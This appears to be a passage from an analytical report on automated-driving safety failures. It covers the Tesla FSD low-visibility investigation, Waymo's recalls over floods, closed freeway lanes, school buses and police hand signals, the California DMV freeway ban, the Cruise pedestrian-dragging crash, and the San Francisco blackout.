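Together, the intervals supply most of the terms of the warning-time condition, and a human driver is responsible for the last part of the response. NHTSA also asks what the car does with its brakes and steering at or before disengagement, which conditions the system cannot recognise, and the greatest distance at which it can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.

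These distances determine how much warning a driver can get. At 70 mph a car travels 31 metres during a one-second warning and 313 metres during a ten-second one. Firm braking from that speed on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 70 metres.

Drivers need time to take over from an automated system before they brake. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) reports an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds across 129 studies. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports times between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds in a driving simulator.

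The table assumes a stationary obstacle in the lane and a driver who takes the average 2.7 seconds, during which the car covers 85 metres.

| Warning before reaching the obstacle | Distance to the obstacle | Distance left when the driver takes over | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 31 m | None | Impact at 70 mph |
| 3 seconds | 94 m | 9 m | Impact at about 65 mph |
| 5 seconds | 156 m | 72 m | The car just stops |
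| 10 seconds | 313 m | 228 m | The car stops with about 158 m to spare |

With a one-second warning, the car hits the obstacle 1.7 seconds before the average driver has taken over. With a ten-second warning, a driver can take up to about 7.8 seconds to take over and still stop, which is enough time for most people but not for the slowest drivers in the simulator. Drivers need less warning if the obstacle is moving. If the vehicle ahead is doing 50 mph, the driver only has to slow down by 20 mph, and a warning of about 3.3 seconds is enough.

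The takeover studies differ somewhat from driving a Tesla. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers faced no emergency, so their long takeover times partly reflect a lack of urgency. Many studies also involve cars that allow the driver to look away, whereas FSD requires constant attention. An alert driver with a foot near the brake might respond in one second. Even then, the car needs 101 metres, or 3.2 seconds, to stop for a stationary obstacle, so an alert "immediately before" a crash would come too late for nearly any driver.

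An early alert may not be enough in thick fog either, because the driver cannot see a hidden car any better than the software can. The Tesla has to be going slowly already, for the same reason that Yu and colleagues limited speed according to a lidar's range. An early alert may help more in glare, because the driver can lower the sun visor or put on sunglasses.

Tesla's cabin camera watches the driver's face and eyes to check for attention. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the owner's manual says that this monitoring does not activate when sunglasses hide the eyes. Low sun can therefore impair the forward cameras and also lead the driver to put on sunglasses that prevent the attention check.

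In 2024 Tesla also softened the "FSD Degraded" alert, changing its colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any study of how the change affected drivers. A driver watching the road, as the manual requires, is more likely to notice a chime than a yellow message on a screen, though removing the chime might make sense if it sounded too often.

### The dispute over radar

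Musk argues that adding a second sensor, radar, can make a system worse. If radar shows an obstacle and the cameras do not, the software has to decide which reading to use, and ordinary car radar produces many misleading reflections. "Vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise", he wrote in messages published by the electric-car site Electrek and quoted in its article *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026). He expected cameras alone to be safer than cameras with radar. He has also argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be enough for a general solution to self-driving.

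In the same messages Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, replied that one did, and Musk did not answer that point. Lambert also writes that Tesla engineers reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

Jalopnik objects that low visibility hardly affects radar or lidar. That is fair for radar, but lidar loses range in heavy rain.

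Musk's argument for cameras alone is strongest in clear weather, where radar adds little to good cameras and its false reflections still cause some problems. Most driving happens in such weather, so an average over all miles could favour cameras alone even if radar would have helped in all nine crashes. Neither side of the public argument has published a comparison of cameras with and without radar in fog, dust and glare, the conditions relevant to NHTSA's case.

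Radar could also be useful without controlling the brakes. If it indicates a large moving object where the cameras show an empty road, the disagreement is evidence that the cameras have degraded. Software could then slow the car gently and alert the driver without determining which sensor is right. A camera-only monitor lacks this independent evidence. Misleading reflections would still cause some false alerts, so the benefit depends on how good the radar is.

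During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the supporting tests and messages. The document is not public, so Electrek is guessing from the title when it says the document almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar detects what cameras miss.

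### Photon counting, driver responsibility and version 15

Tesla tries to overcome glare with a method it calls direct photon counting. Normally, a processor turns a camera's raw sensor readings into a picture for human eyes, losing detail in the brightest and darkest areas. Tesla feeds the readings to its neural network more directly. Basenor's *How Tesla FSD Sees Through Extreme Glare Better Than You Can* (2026), a post by a seller of Tesla accessories, repeats the company's claim that the network can resolve detail in near-darkness and direct glare at once. According to NHTSA, Tesla described the method on an April 2025 earnings call as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation caused by glare.

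The method could plausibly help when the sensor captured the detail but image processing discarded it. It cannot recover detail where light has driven a pixel to its maximum reading, or contrast that fog or dust removed before the light reached the sensor. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its tests, the hardware and software versions that have the feature, and an assessment of whether the feature would have helped in each crash.

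Tesla also points to the driver. It says FSD handles most aspects of driving but requires people to stay attentive and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026). On this view, the main safeguard is a driver who is already watching the road and can see the fog, and the alert is a backup. The argument has force, because someone who drives into a bank of fog at 70 mph has made a mistake whichever system is engaged.

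It is weaker where drivers do not know that they need to act. NHTSA writes that the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest some drivers may have been unaware that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they were responsible for intervening. Tesla has also undercut its own instructions. When a user on X asked whether a driver could text while using FSD, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

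Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked in an email how Tesla reconciled its manuals, which tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and remain attentive, with a feature that could encourage drowsy drivers to turn on FSD.

Newer software may handle these conditions better. Version 14.3.2, from May 2026, included an image-processing network that Tesla designed for rare and low-visibility scenes, according to Basenor. Version 15 began reaching customers on November 21, 2026, and Tesla credits it with "25x better handling of safety critical cases". *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) notes that the company has not defined a critical intervention or stated the baseline for the comparison. If the figure counts only the times when drivers took over, it omits hazards in fog that neither the software nor the driver saw.

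Tesla also promises in the release notes that the car will adapt its speed better to bad weather, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*. UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15* reports that version 15 relaxes attention monitoring in the faster driving profiles, where the car covers more ground each second, although the monitoring should work more often for drivers in hats and sunglasses.

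Tesla's broader safety figures are favourable. Over 12 months, it counted one major collision per 6,006,200 miles with FSD engaged, against one per 660,164 miles for the average US driver. Cars with FSD engaged therefore travelled about nine times as far per major collision as the average US driver, and about three times as far as Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. Tesla acknowledges in *Article 39*, its page of evidence for European regulators, that drivers choose where and when to use FSD, which may bias such comparisons. To address this, it ran tests on fixed routes in six European cities and split the results by weather and time of day.

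Tesla's ratio of nine could be correct even if FSD had a high collision rate in poor visibility. Suppose that one FSD mile in a thousand passes through blinding glare, thick fog or dust, and that major collisions are 100 times as frequent there as elsewhere. (Both figures are invented.) FSD would have one major collision per 66,000 miles in those conditions, ten times the average driver's overall rate. People also crash more often in fog, so a fair comparison would need the rates for FSD and human drivers in the same weather.

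Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was active in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's July letter uses a 15-second window. Tesla's statistics would therefore leave out a crash that happened eight seconds after FSD handed over control, but NHTSA's investigation would cover it.

### Tesla's answers and the state of the case

Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. A week before, the company asked for more time on eight of the 24 questions, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", validation in reduced visibility and the individual crashes. NHTSA extended the deadline for these eight to September 23, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Answers to the questions about intervals and detection distances were still due on August 12.

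No public version of the answers is known as of early December 2026, and a full one may never be released. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that the agency released none of one response from the earlier phase because Tesla claimed confidentiality for all of it. In April 2026, in a case brought by the Washington Post, a federal judge ruled that crash narratives and software versions in Tesla's safety records may stay secret. But the judge did not accept that NHTSA had shown harm from disclosing the data on operational design domains, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

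The investigation still appears to be open, and no recall or closing notice is known. According to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, NHTSA must carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, so the case has reached the stage where the agency can seek one.

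## Waymo robotaxis, flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

Tesla's software drove on through fog and glare because it detected them late or not at all. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, detected flood water on the road ahead, slowed down, but still drove into it. That month, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones, and by November 9 Waymo had counted 18 more entries into closed freeway lanes. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so its software has to choose the right response as well as detect the hazard.

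Waymo filed recalls with NHTSA over these events. It owns all the cars and carries out a recall by sending them new software or narrowing the conditions in which they may drive. Between December 2025 and November 2026 it filed one recall about floods, two about closed freeway lanes, one about stopped school buses and one about police hand signals.

### Flood water on a 40 mph road

Waymo described the San Antonio event on May 6 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the form manufacturers use to report defects. The road had a 40 mph speed limit, and the flooded section was "untraversable". The software detected "potentially untraversable flood water" but continued at reduced speed. Waymo says all 3,791 recalled vehicles have the defect and "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane on a higher-speed road.

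Under ISO 21448, this was a known hazard. Waymo's engineers had foreseen flood water and built software to detect it, and the detection worked. The car could probably have stopped, too, although Waymo has not published the distance at which it detected the water. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, a car that takes half a second to respond needs about 50 metres to stop from 40 mph, but only about 15 metres from 20 mph.

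The filing does not explain why the cars behave differently on faster roads. One plausible reason is that stopping in a live lane risks a collision from behind, while the sensors detect the water's surface but not reliably its depth. Slowing down is a sensible compromise for a puddle, but it does not keep the car out of a flood.

The conditions that day were also within Waymo's own limits. Its California statement includes all rain in the domain and sets no maximum depth for standing water. That statement does not apply in Texas, but Waymo's recall remedy was to exclude "additional operating conditions", which implies that the limits in force on April 20 allowed them.

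### An interim remedy without a final one

On the day of the event, Waymo narrowed the limits on when and where every affected car could drive. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. A weather control might, for example, call cars in before a storm, and a map change might close a fast road that runs through a low-lying creek bed. Four days later, Waymo's internal Safety Board decided to conduct a recall.

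The interim remedy makes a car less likely to encounter a flooded road but does not change how the car responds to one.

About a week after announcing the recall in May, Waymo paused service in Atlanta and San Antonio because of flooding, according to TechCrunch's *Waymo halts freeway rides after robotaxis struggle in construction zones* (2026). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the pauses in Georgia and Texas came after robotaxis entered flooded streets. Waymo's May 6 filing mentions only the car in San Antonio, so the trouble in Atlanta probably came after the interim remedy took effect, though neither outlet dates it. Pausing service across a whole city is a broader form of that remedy.

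Waymo wrote in May that it was developing the final remedy. NHTSA marked the remedy as "not supplied" in its reply and required an amended report. Waymo does not appear to have filed one by early December 2026, seven months later, although it took only 15 days to do so for the freeway recall.

### Closed ramps and coned-off lanes

Waymo began carrying the public on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. A spokesperson said Waymo's cars had already driven on California highways for years, according to Newsweek's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

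The first known failures at closures came about five months after the launch. On April 11, 2026, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and five more cars did the same on April 19. Waymo describes these zones as "pre-planned" in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), so it could in principle have routed its cars around them. The company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on April 20. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars detect and respond to closures.

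On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area entered lanes with active construction by driving between the cones that marked the closure. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, and Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways in all four areas where it had been doing so.

Elliot Slade, who rode in a Waymo that month, told CBS News there were construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up". The car eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. A car that enters a closed lane by mistake can still limit the danger by slowing down or stopping, but by Slade's account this one did neither for some time. The defect Waymo reported is that its cars may enter construction zones and drive there "at speed".

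Waymo attributed the May events to its cars failing to recognise the construction zone, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. It did not say which cause applied to which car or what the other hazards were.

The two causes need different fixes. A driving program typically generates several possible paths and gives each one a penalty for every risk it detects. Suppose braking hard behind a slow truck adds 8 points and crossing a line of cones adds 5. (Waymo has not published how its software weighs such risks, and these numbers are invented.) The software then steers through the cones even if it has recognised every one, so better recognition would not help. Engineers have to raise the penalty for entering a closed lane, but if they raise it too far, a car may hit something when crossing the cones was the only way to avoid it.

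The software remedy addressed both causes. Cars now recognize construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, slow down when they detect that they may be in one, and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures and expanded the role of remote assistance, in which people respond to a car's requests for help without driving it.

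### When freeway service resumed

In the first version of the recall, filed on June 17, Waymo promised a remedy but did not describe it in detail. In the amended version of July 2, Waymo wrote that it had started updating the cars on June 16, started to resume freeway operations on June 25, and finished the update on June 29.

Press reports date Waymo's return to freeways more than a month later. A spokesperson said on July 29 that Waymo was "welcoming riders on freeways again", starting in Phoenix (*Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*). Barmann (2026) expected the cars to return to Bay Area freeways within days of July 30 (*Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

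Both dates can be right. The filing refers to freeway "operations" and the spokesperson to riders, so the cars may have driven on freeways for about five weeks without paying passengers. Waymo has not confirmed this. The date matters for judging the remedy, because the time to the next failure is a month shorter if counted from the public launch.

### Eleven more entries in the autumn

Waymo filed recall 26E086 on November 19, covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire driverless fleet. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the recall documents list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong based on the same recall, reports that the eight cars did not correctly recognise lanes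 closed with cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. As in May, a car could keep driving at high speed after entering.

Waymo restricted its cars on November 6 to reduce their exposure to freeway closures. Three days later, three cars drove into areas that road crews had marked off with cones. Waymo added restrictions on November 10 and 11, and by November 11 all 4,488 vehicles had an interim remedy that keeps them off freeways entirely.

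In a separate incident, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that others could clear debris, a manoeuvre known as a traffic break. A driverless Waymo passed the waiting traffic and tried to get around the patrol cars, briefly using the shoulder. Several officers had to block it with their cruisers before it stayed back, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), and a video drew more than 3.3 million views. The Highway Patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

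A moving line of police cars is harder for a robotaxi to handle than a row of cones, because no map could have shown the closure an hour earlier and it consisted only of the way other vehicles were driving.

The reported dates of these events differ. A California DMV spokesperson said three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5 and the traffic break took place on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo's recall dates its group of three to November 9. There may have been two groups of three, or one of the dates may be wrong. If all three cars entered on November 5, they did so before Waymo narrowed the limits, and the case against the narrowing largely disappears. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, published on Tuesday, November 17, places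 the Burlingame entries in the previous week, which fits November 9.

Federal crash records would not have revealed the pattern, because a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything produces no crash report. At the time of the June recall, NHTSA's data included four incidents involving Waymo cars on or near freeways in the Phoenix area, none of which involved a construction zone. Waymo's own filing lists six cases of its cars entering construction zones in Phoenix in April alone.

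### Days from each fix to the next failure

The table uses Waymo's dates for the freeway events.

| Restriction or fix | Next known failure | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| April 20: weather and map limits against floods | Cars enter flooded streets; service paused by May 21 | 31 at most |
| April 20 at the earliest: freeway limits after the Phoenix entries | May 18: seven cars in the Bay Area | 28 at most |
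| June 29: new software on every driverless car | October 1 at the earliest: first of eight entries | 94, if the first fell on October 1 |
| July 29: public freeway rides resume with that software | The same entry | 64, if the first fell on October 1 |
| November 6: limits narrowed to avoid closures | November 9: three cars | 3 |
| November 11: no driverless freeway driving | None known by early December | Not comparable |

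The software remedy seems to have lasted longest, but the figure of 94 days is uncertain. Waymo may have started its count on October 1 for reasons of its own, in which case there could have been earlier entries. The limits after Phoenix are also hard to date, because Waymo did not publish the day it lifted them. If it lifted them in mid-May, the cars may have lasted only a few days before failing again.

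Even exact dates would not give a failure rate. The expected number of entries is the number of closures the cars meet multiplied by the chance that a car enters each one, and dates provide neither figure. Freeway driving fell to zero or close to it for over a month from May 19, and *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that service then began to return. CBS News dates the start of freeway rides in Austin to September. The number of vehicles that Waymo listed in recalls covering both generations of its system rose by 18 per cent between April and November, from 3,791 to 4,488. Because of that growth, entries per day could increase even if each car had become better at avoiding them.

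The three days in November are too short an interval to prove much. There were eight entries between October 1 and November 6, or about one every four and a half days. If entries were independent and came at that constant rate, the chance of three or more in the next three days would be about 3 per cent, which would suggest that the narrower limits did nothing or made things worse.

But entries are not independent, because all the cars run the same software and a single closure can affect every Waymo that takes the same road that night. Five cars failed in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. If the three cars on November 9 all encountered the same closure, they are better counted as one event, and at the earlier rate the chance of at least one event in three days is nearly 50 per cent. In that case, three days provide almost no evidence about the new limits. Had the mileage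 stayed the same, Waymo would have needed about two weeks without an entry for good evidence of an improvement, and longer if the entries came in clusters.

Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, so eight entries in 37 days is roughly one per 330,000 trips. Many of those trips never used a freeway, and only a fraction of freeway trips encountered a closure. The chance of failure per closure, which matters most to a road crew, could therefore be thousands of times higher. Only Waymo has the data to calculate it.

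### School buses and police hand signals

Waymo's software also prioritized the wrong hazard at school buses. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo's cars stopped, but some drove on before the bus had finished. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the software includes features to keep a car from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A waiting car could calculate that it was impeding the school bus or another priority vehicle and move off to clear the way.

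Those features had existed for some time without causing this behaviour, which appeared only after a software release on August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. Patriot's clock error had similarly become dangerous after engineers improved one part of the program. The evidence Waymo had gathered before August about its cars' behaviour at school buses no longer applied to the new version, although the buses and streets had not changed.

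Field monitoring detected the first known event on September 22, 2025. Waymo's engineers traced the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The violations continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report, notes that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. These later violations may have had other causes, since cars can pass a school bus for several reasons and Waymo's fix addressed the one it had identified. More cars were also on the road after the fix.

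Recall 26E087, filed on the same day as the freeway recall, concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. On May 8, 2026, a Waymo stopped correctly at an officer's signal, but passing traffic then hid the officer. When the intersection ahead looked clear, the car moved off without permission and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following a person's instruction while that person was out of sight. Waymo knows of no other collision from this cause. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* dates the start of the software update to mid-September, four months after the crash. Waymo completed the update on November 6.

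A runtime monitor that checked only for poor sensor data would have raised no alarm in this case, because the cameras worked and their view of the intersection was accurate but incomplete. The monitor would have needed a different rule, such as one that kept the car waiting when the officer was no longer in view.

### California's power over operating limits

California's new rules of April 2026 also let the DMV impose targeted operating restrictions on a driverless fleet to protect public safety. The DMV can use them to remove only one part of a company's operating domain, whereas suspending Waymo's permits would have ended its driverless service throughout the state.

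On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits. The DMV found that driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working, even after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The order has no end date. To get it lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within the declared domain.

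The order therefore overrides part of the company's declaration, which lists freeways at all speed limits and all hours. It also shifts the burden of proof to Waymo, which could previously use freeways unless the DMV found a reason to intervene. The company must now show that freeways fall within the conditions its system was validated for before its driverless cars may return to them.

It is less clear how much the California DMV can see directly. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV explains that a manufacturer must describe how its evidence supports its safety case but need not submit all the evidence, which may be "highly technical and voluminous". The department instead relies on regular data reports and a new power to request information about particular incidents. It also dropped the requirement to report each time a test driver switched the automation off, because it found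 that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety.

A test driver's takeover now counts if it responds to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. That definition fits a failed sensor better than a case where every component works but the software steers through a gap in the cones, though a manufacturer could reasonably classify that as a failure too. In November the DMV could draw on a viral video and the Highway Patrol, but it might take longer to learn of a less visible fault.

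### What narrower limits can achieve

When a company or regulator narrows the operating limits, the system encounters the troublesome condition less often. In the two-rate formula given at the start, this reduces q, the share of time spent outside the validated envelope, but doesn't change λ_out, the failure rate outside it. A successful software fix lowers λ_out instead.

Narrowing the conditions in which the cars drive is faster than fixing their software. Waymo changed its flood limits within a day, but a software fix for the freeway problem only began reaching the cars four weeks after May 18. Narrowing is also safer, because a car can't fail on a road it stays off, while a software change can introduce a new fault, as happened with the school buses.

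The effect of restricting where robotaxis drive depends on whether anybody can predict where a hazard will appear. Fast roads that flood in heavy rain are fairly predictable, and a map can exclude them. A burst water main can flood a street on a dry day, and weather controls would not stop a car from driving into it. Planned roadworks follow a schedule, but traffic breaks and lane closures after crashes do not.

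The encounters that remain after narrowing are therefore likely to be the harder ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that each month cars meet 900 freeway closures that are on a published schedule and 100 that are improvised, and that they wrongly enter 0.5 per cent of the scheduled closures and 5 per cent of the improvised ones. That makes about 9.5 entries a month. If Waymo avoids every scheduled closure, it removes 90 per cent of the encounters but still has 5 entries, a reduction of less than half. The restriction would then appear to have barely worked, even if it did exactly what Waymo intended.

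A limit also has to be enforceable. A car can check a ban on freeways against its map, but a ban on closed lanes is useless on its own because it depends on the car recognising that a lane is closed, the ability that had failed. Waymo's November 6 measure was only partly enforceable because it relied on knowing in advance where closures were likely, and three cars still encountered closures.

Staying off freeways altogether makes trips longer and keeps the cars on city streets among pedestrians and cyclists for more of the time, though at lower speeds. Waymo's remedy for flooding is harder to assess because the company does not publish which roads or hours it excludes. Passengers and regulators cannot tell whether Waymo has since relaxed the limits again, or whether the cars now stop for water.

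### Waymo's reply

Waymo calls the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach to validating and refining our technology", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The company says that none of the eleven closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, and that its cars outperform comparable human drivers. It also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets, which went beyond what California required.

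Some of this is persuasive. Because Waymo owns its fleet, it can find similar events in its own records and change every car within days, more reliably than any maker of privately owned cars can. It reported the entries into construction zones even though nobody was hurt. Human drivers enter construction zones too, but neither Waymo nor the DMV has published a comparison of how often each does so.

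The overall crash record is a weaker answer to the DMV's objection because, like Tesla's average, it provides little evidence about rare conditions, such as the few minutes a car spends near a road crew. The absence of injuries in eleven incidents is also limited evidence. Even if one incident in ten injured somebody, there would be about a 31 per cent chance of no injuries in eleven.

The process can fairly be called refinement if each fix is followed by evidence that it worked. After the June remedy, Waymo brought cars back gradually and promised to watch them closely. It did not restrict them again until November, although the entries it later counted began in October. The public record does not show when Waymo learned of each entry.

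As of November 30, Waymo had no final remedy for the closed lanes. It is continuing to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel who can take over before a car reaches the cones. The DMV's published conditions do not specify how much testing would be enough. If cars used to enter one closure in 1,000 (another invented rate), Waymo would need about 3,000 closures without an entry to be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen. It could stage closures on a test track much faster, but those would include only the arrangements of cones, trucks and patrol cars that its engineers had thought of.

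## Two failed fallbacks: Cruise in 2023 and the San Francisco blackout of 2025

Narrower operating limits reduce the number of unfamiliar situations a robotaxi meets, but some always remain. For those, makers provide a fallback, such as pulling over or asking remote staff for help. In two cases, the fallback worked as designed and did harm. On October 2, 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, pulled over with an injured pedestrian underneath it. On December 20, 2025, Waymo cars in San Francisco stopped at traffic lights that had lost power, asked for help, and waited in the road as requests piled up.

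### The Cruise crash second by second

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash for the boards of Cruise and General Motors, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data in a technical annex. Cruise (2024) filed the report and annex with the California Public Utilities Commission.

At about 9:29 p.m., the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light to cross Market Street, next to a Nissan with a human driver. Both cars set off when the light turned green. A pedestrian then walked into the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's lane, where the Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

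The times in the table count from the moment the robotaxi's bumper touched her.

| Seconds | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Events | Software's estimate and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She enters the crosswalk | Predicts that she will clear its lane, and keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | About 15 | She is in the Nissan's lane | Predicts paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but checks them only against its own path |
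| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Predicts that neither will enter its lane |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands 21.5 feet (6.55 metres) ahead | Tracks her only intermittently, and does not brake |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | She lies in its path | Detects occupied space ahead, and starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her | Detects a collision, but places it on the car's side |
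| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops on top of her | Finds the location unacceptable for stopping |
| 1.83 to 8.8 | Up to 7.7 | The car drags her about 20 feet (6 metres) | Pulls over, without classifying or tracking her |

She landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before contact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only by requesting the brakes by that moment, so its software would have needed to react instantly. Alert human drivers typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect, so Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too.

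*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) begins its analysis earlier in the crash sequence. The robotaxi sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was walking across its lane, although California law tells drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. It also had the data to predict the Nissan's collision almost two seconds before it happened. At 13.5 mph the car would have needed only about 54 per cent of the braking distance it needed at 18.4 mph, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The two analyses are compatible, since the crash was almost inevitable by the time she landed, but a more cautious car would have approached the crosswalk more slowly.

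### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on the type of object, the side of the impact and the estimated severity. The car stayed where it was in some cases, but in many others it pulled over to get out of traffic.

The software inferred the side of the impact from the object's last tracked position. The car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar sensors, and only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was in view. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. Cruise had ranked side impacts as less severe than frontal ones, so the software ordered a pullover instead of an emergency stop.

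The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover is supposed to end, but Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and the car drove on. The car would apparently have stayed still if the map had been correct or if the software had correctly identified the side of impact. Better recognition of pedestrians alone would not have helped, because the software responded to a collision with any object other than a vehicle as if it had hit a person.

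The car stopped after 20 feet because of a monitor meant to detect a different problem. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion and held back a rear wheel, and the resulting mismatch in wheel speeds put the car into a degraded state that ended the manoeuvre. Without that monitor, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Exponent found no failed hardware and no software fault that could have contributed. The case therefore falls under ISO 21448, like the flooded road in San Antonio.

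Remote staff in Arizona could not have intervened, because the car stood still for only a twentieth of a second. They connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. According to notes from Cruise's interviews, one of them saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps. Koopman argues that the software should have needed a remote operator's permission before moving again, since it had just lost track of a pedestrian and then hit something.

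### What Cruise told regulators and what it changed

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the morning of October 3, but the company did not state it plainly to regulators. In meetings that day, Cruise tried to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", and internet trouble probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Quinn Emanuel found no proof of an intent to mislead, but it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and two days later Cruise paused its driverless fleet everywhere.

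Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the driving software. After the crash had shown its engineers what to look for, Cruise spent three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations. It estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had then driven a little over five million miles in total. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is between 5 and 39 per cent, so that mileage would probably not have revealed the problem.

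Cruise changed the collision software so that the car would have remained stationary on October 2. The change fixes that case but also makes stopping in the lane more common, and the drawbacks of that response became clear two years later in the San Francisco blackout.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco, Fortune (2025) reported. Many traffic lights went dark.

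Before the blackout, Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver halts and then takes a turn. Sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

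Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a later filing with state regulators. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking cars or calling them back to the depot. Some cars had stopped with their hazard lights blinking before an intersection, and others in the middle of one.

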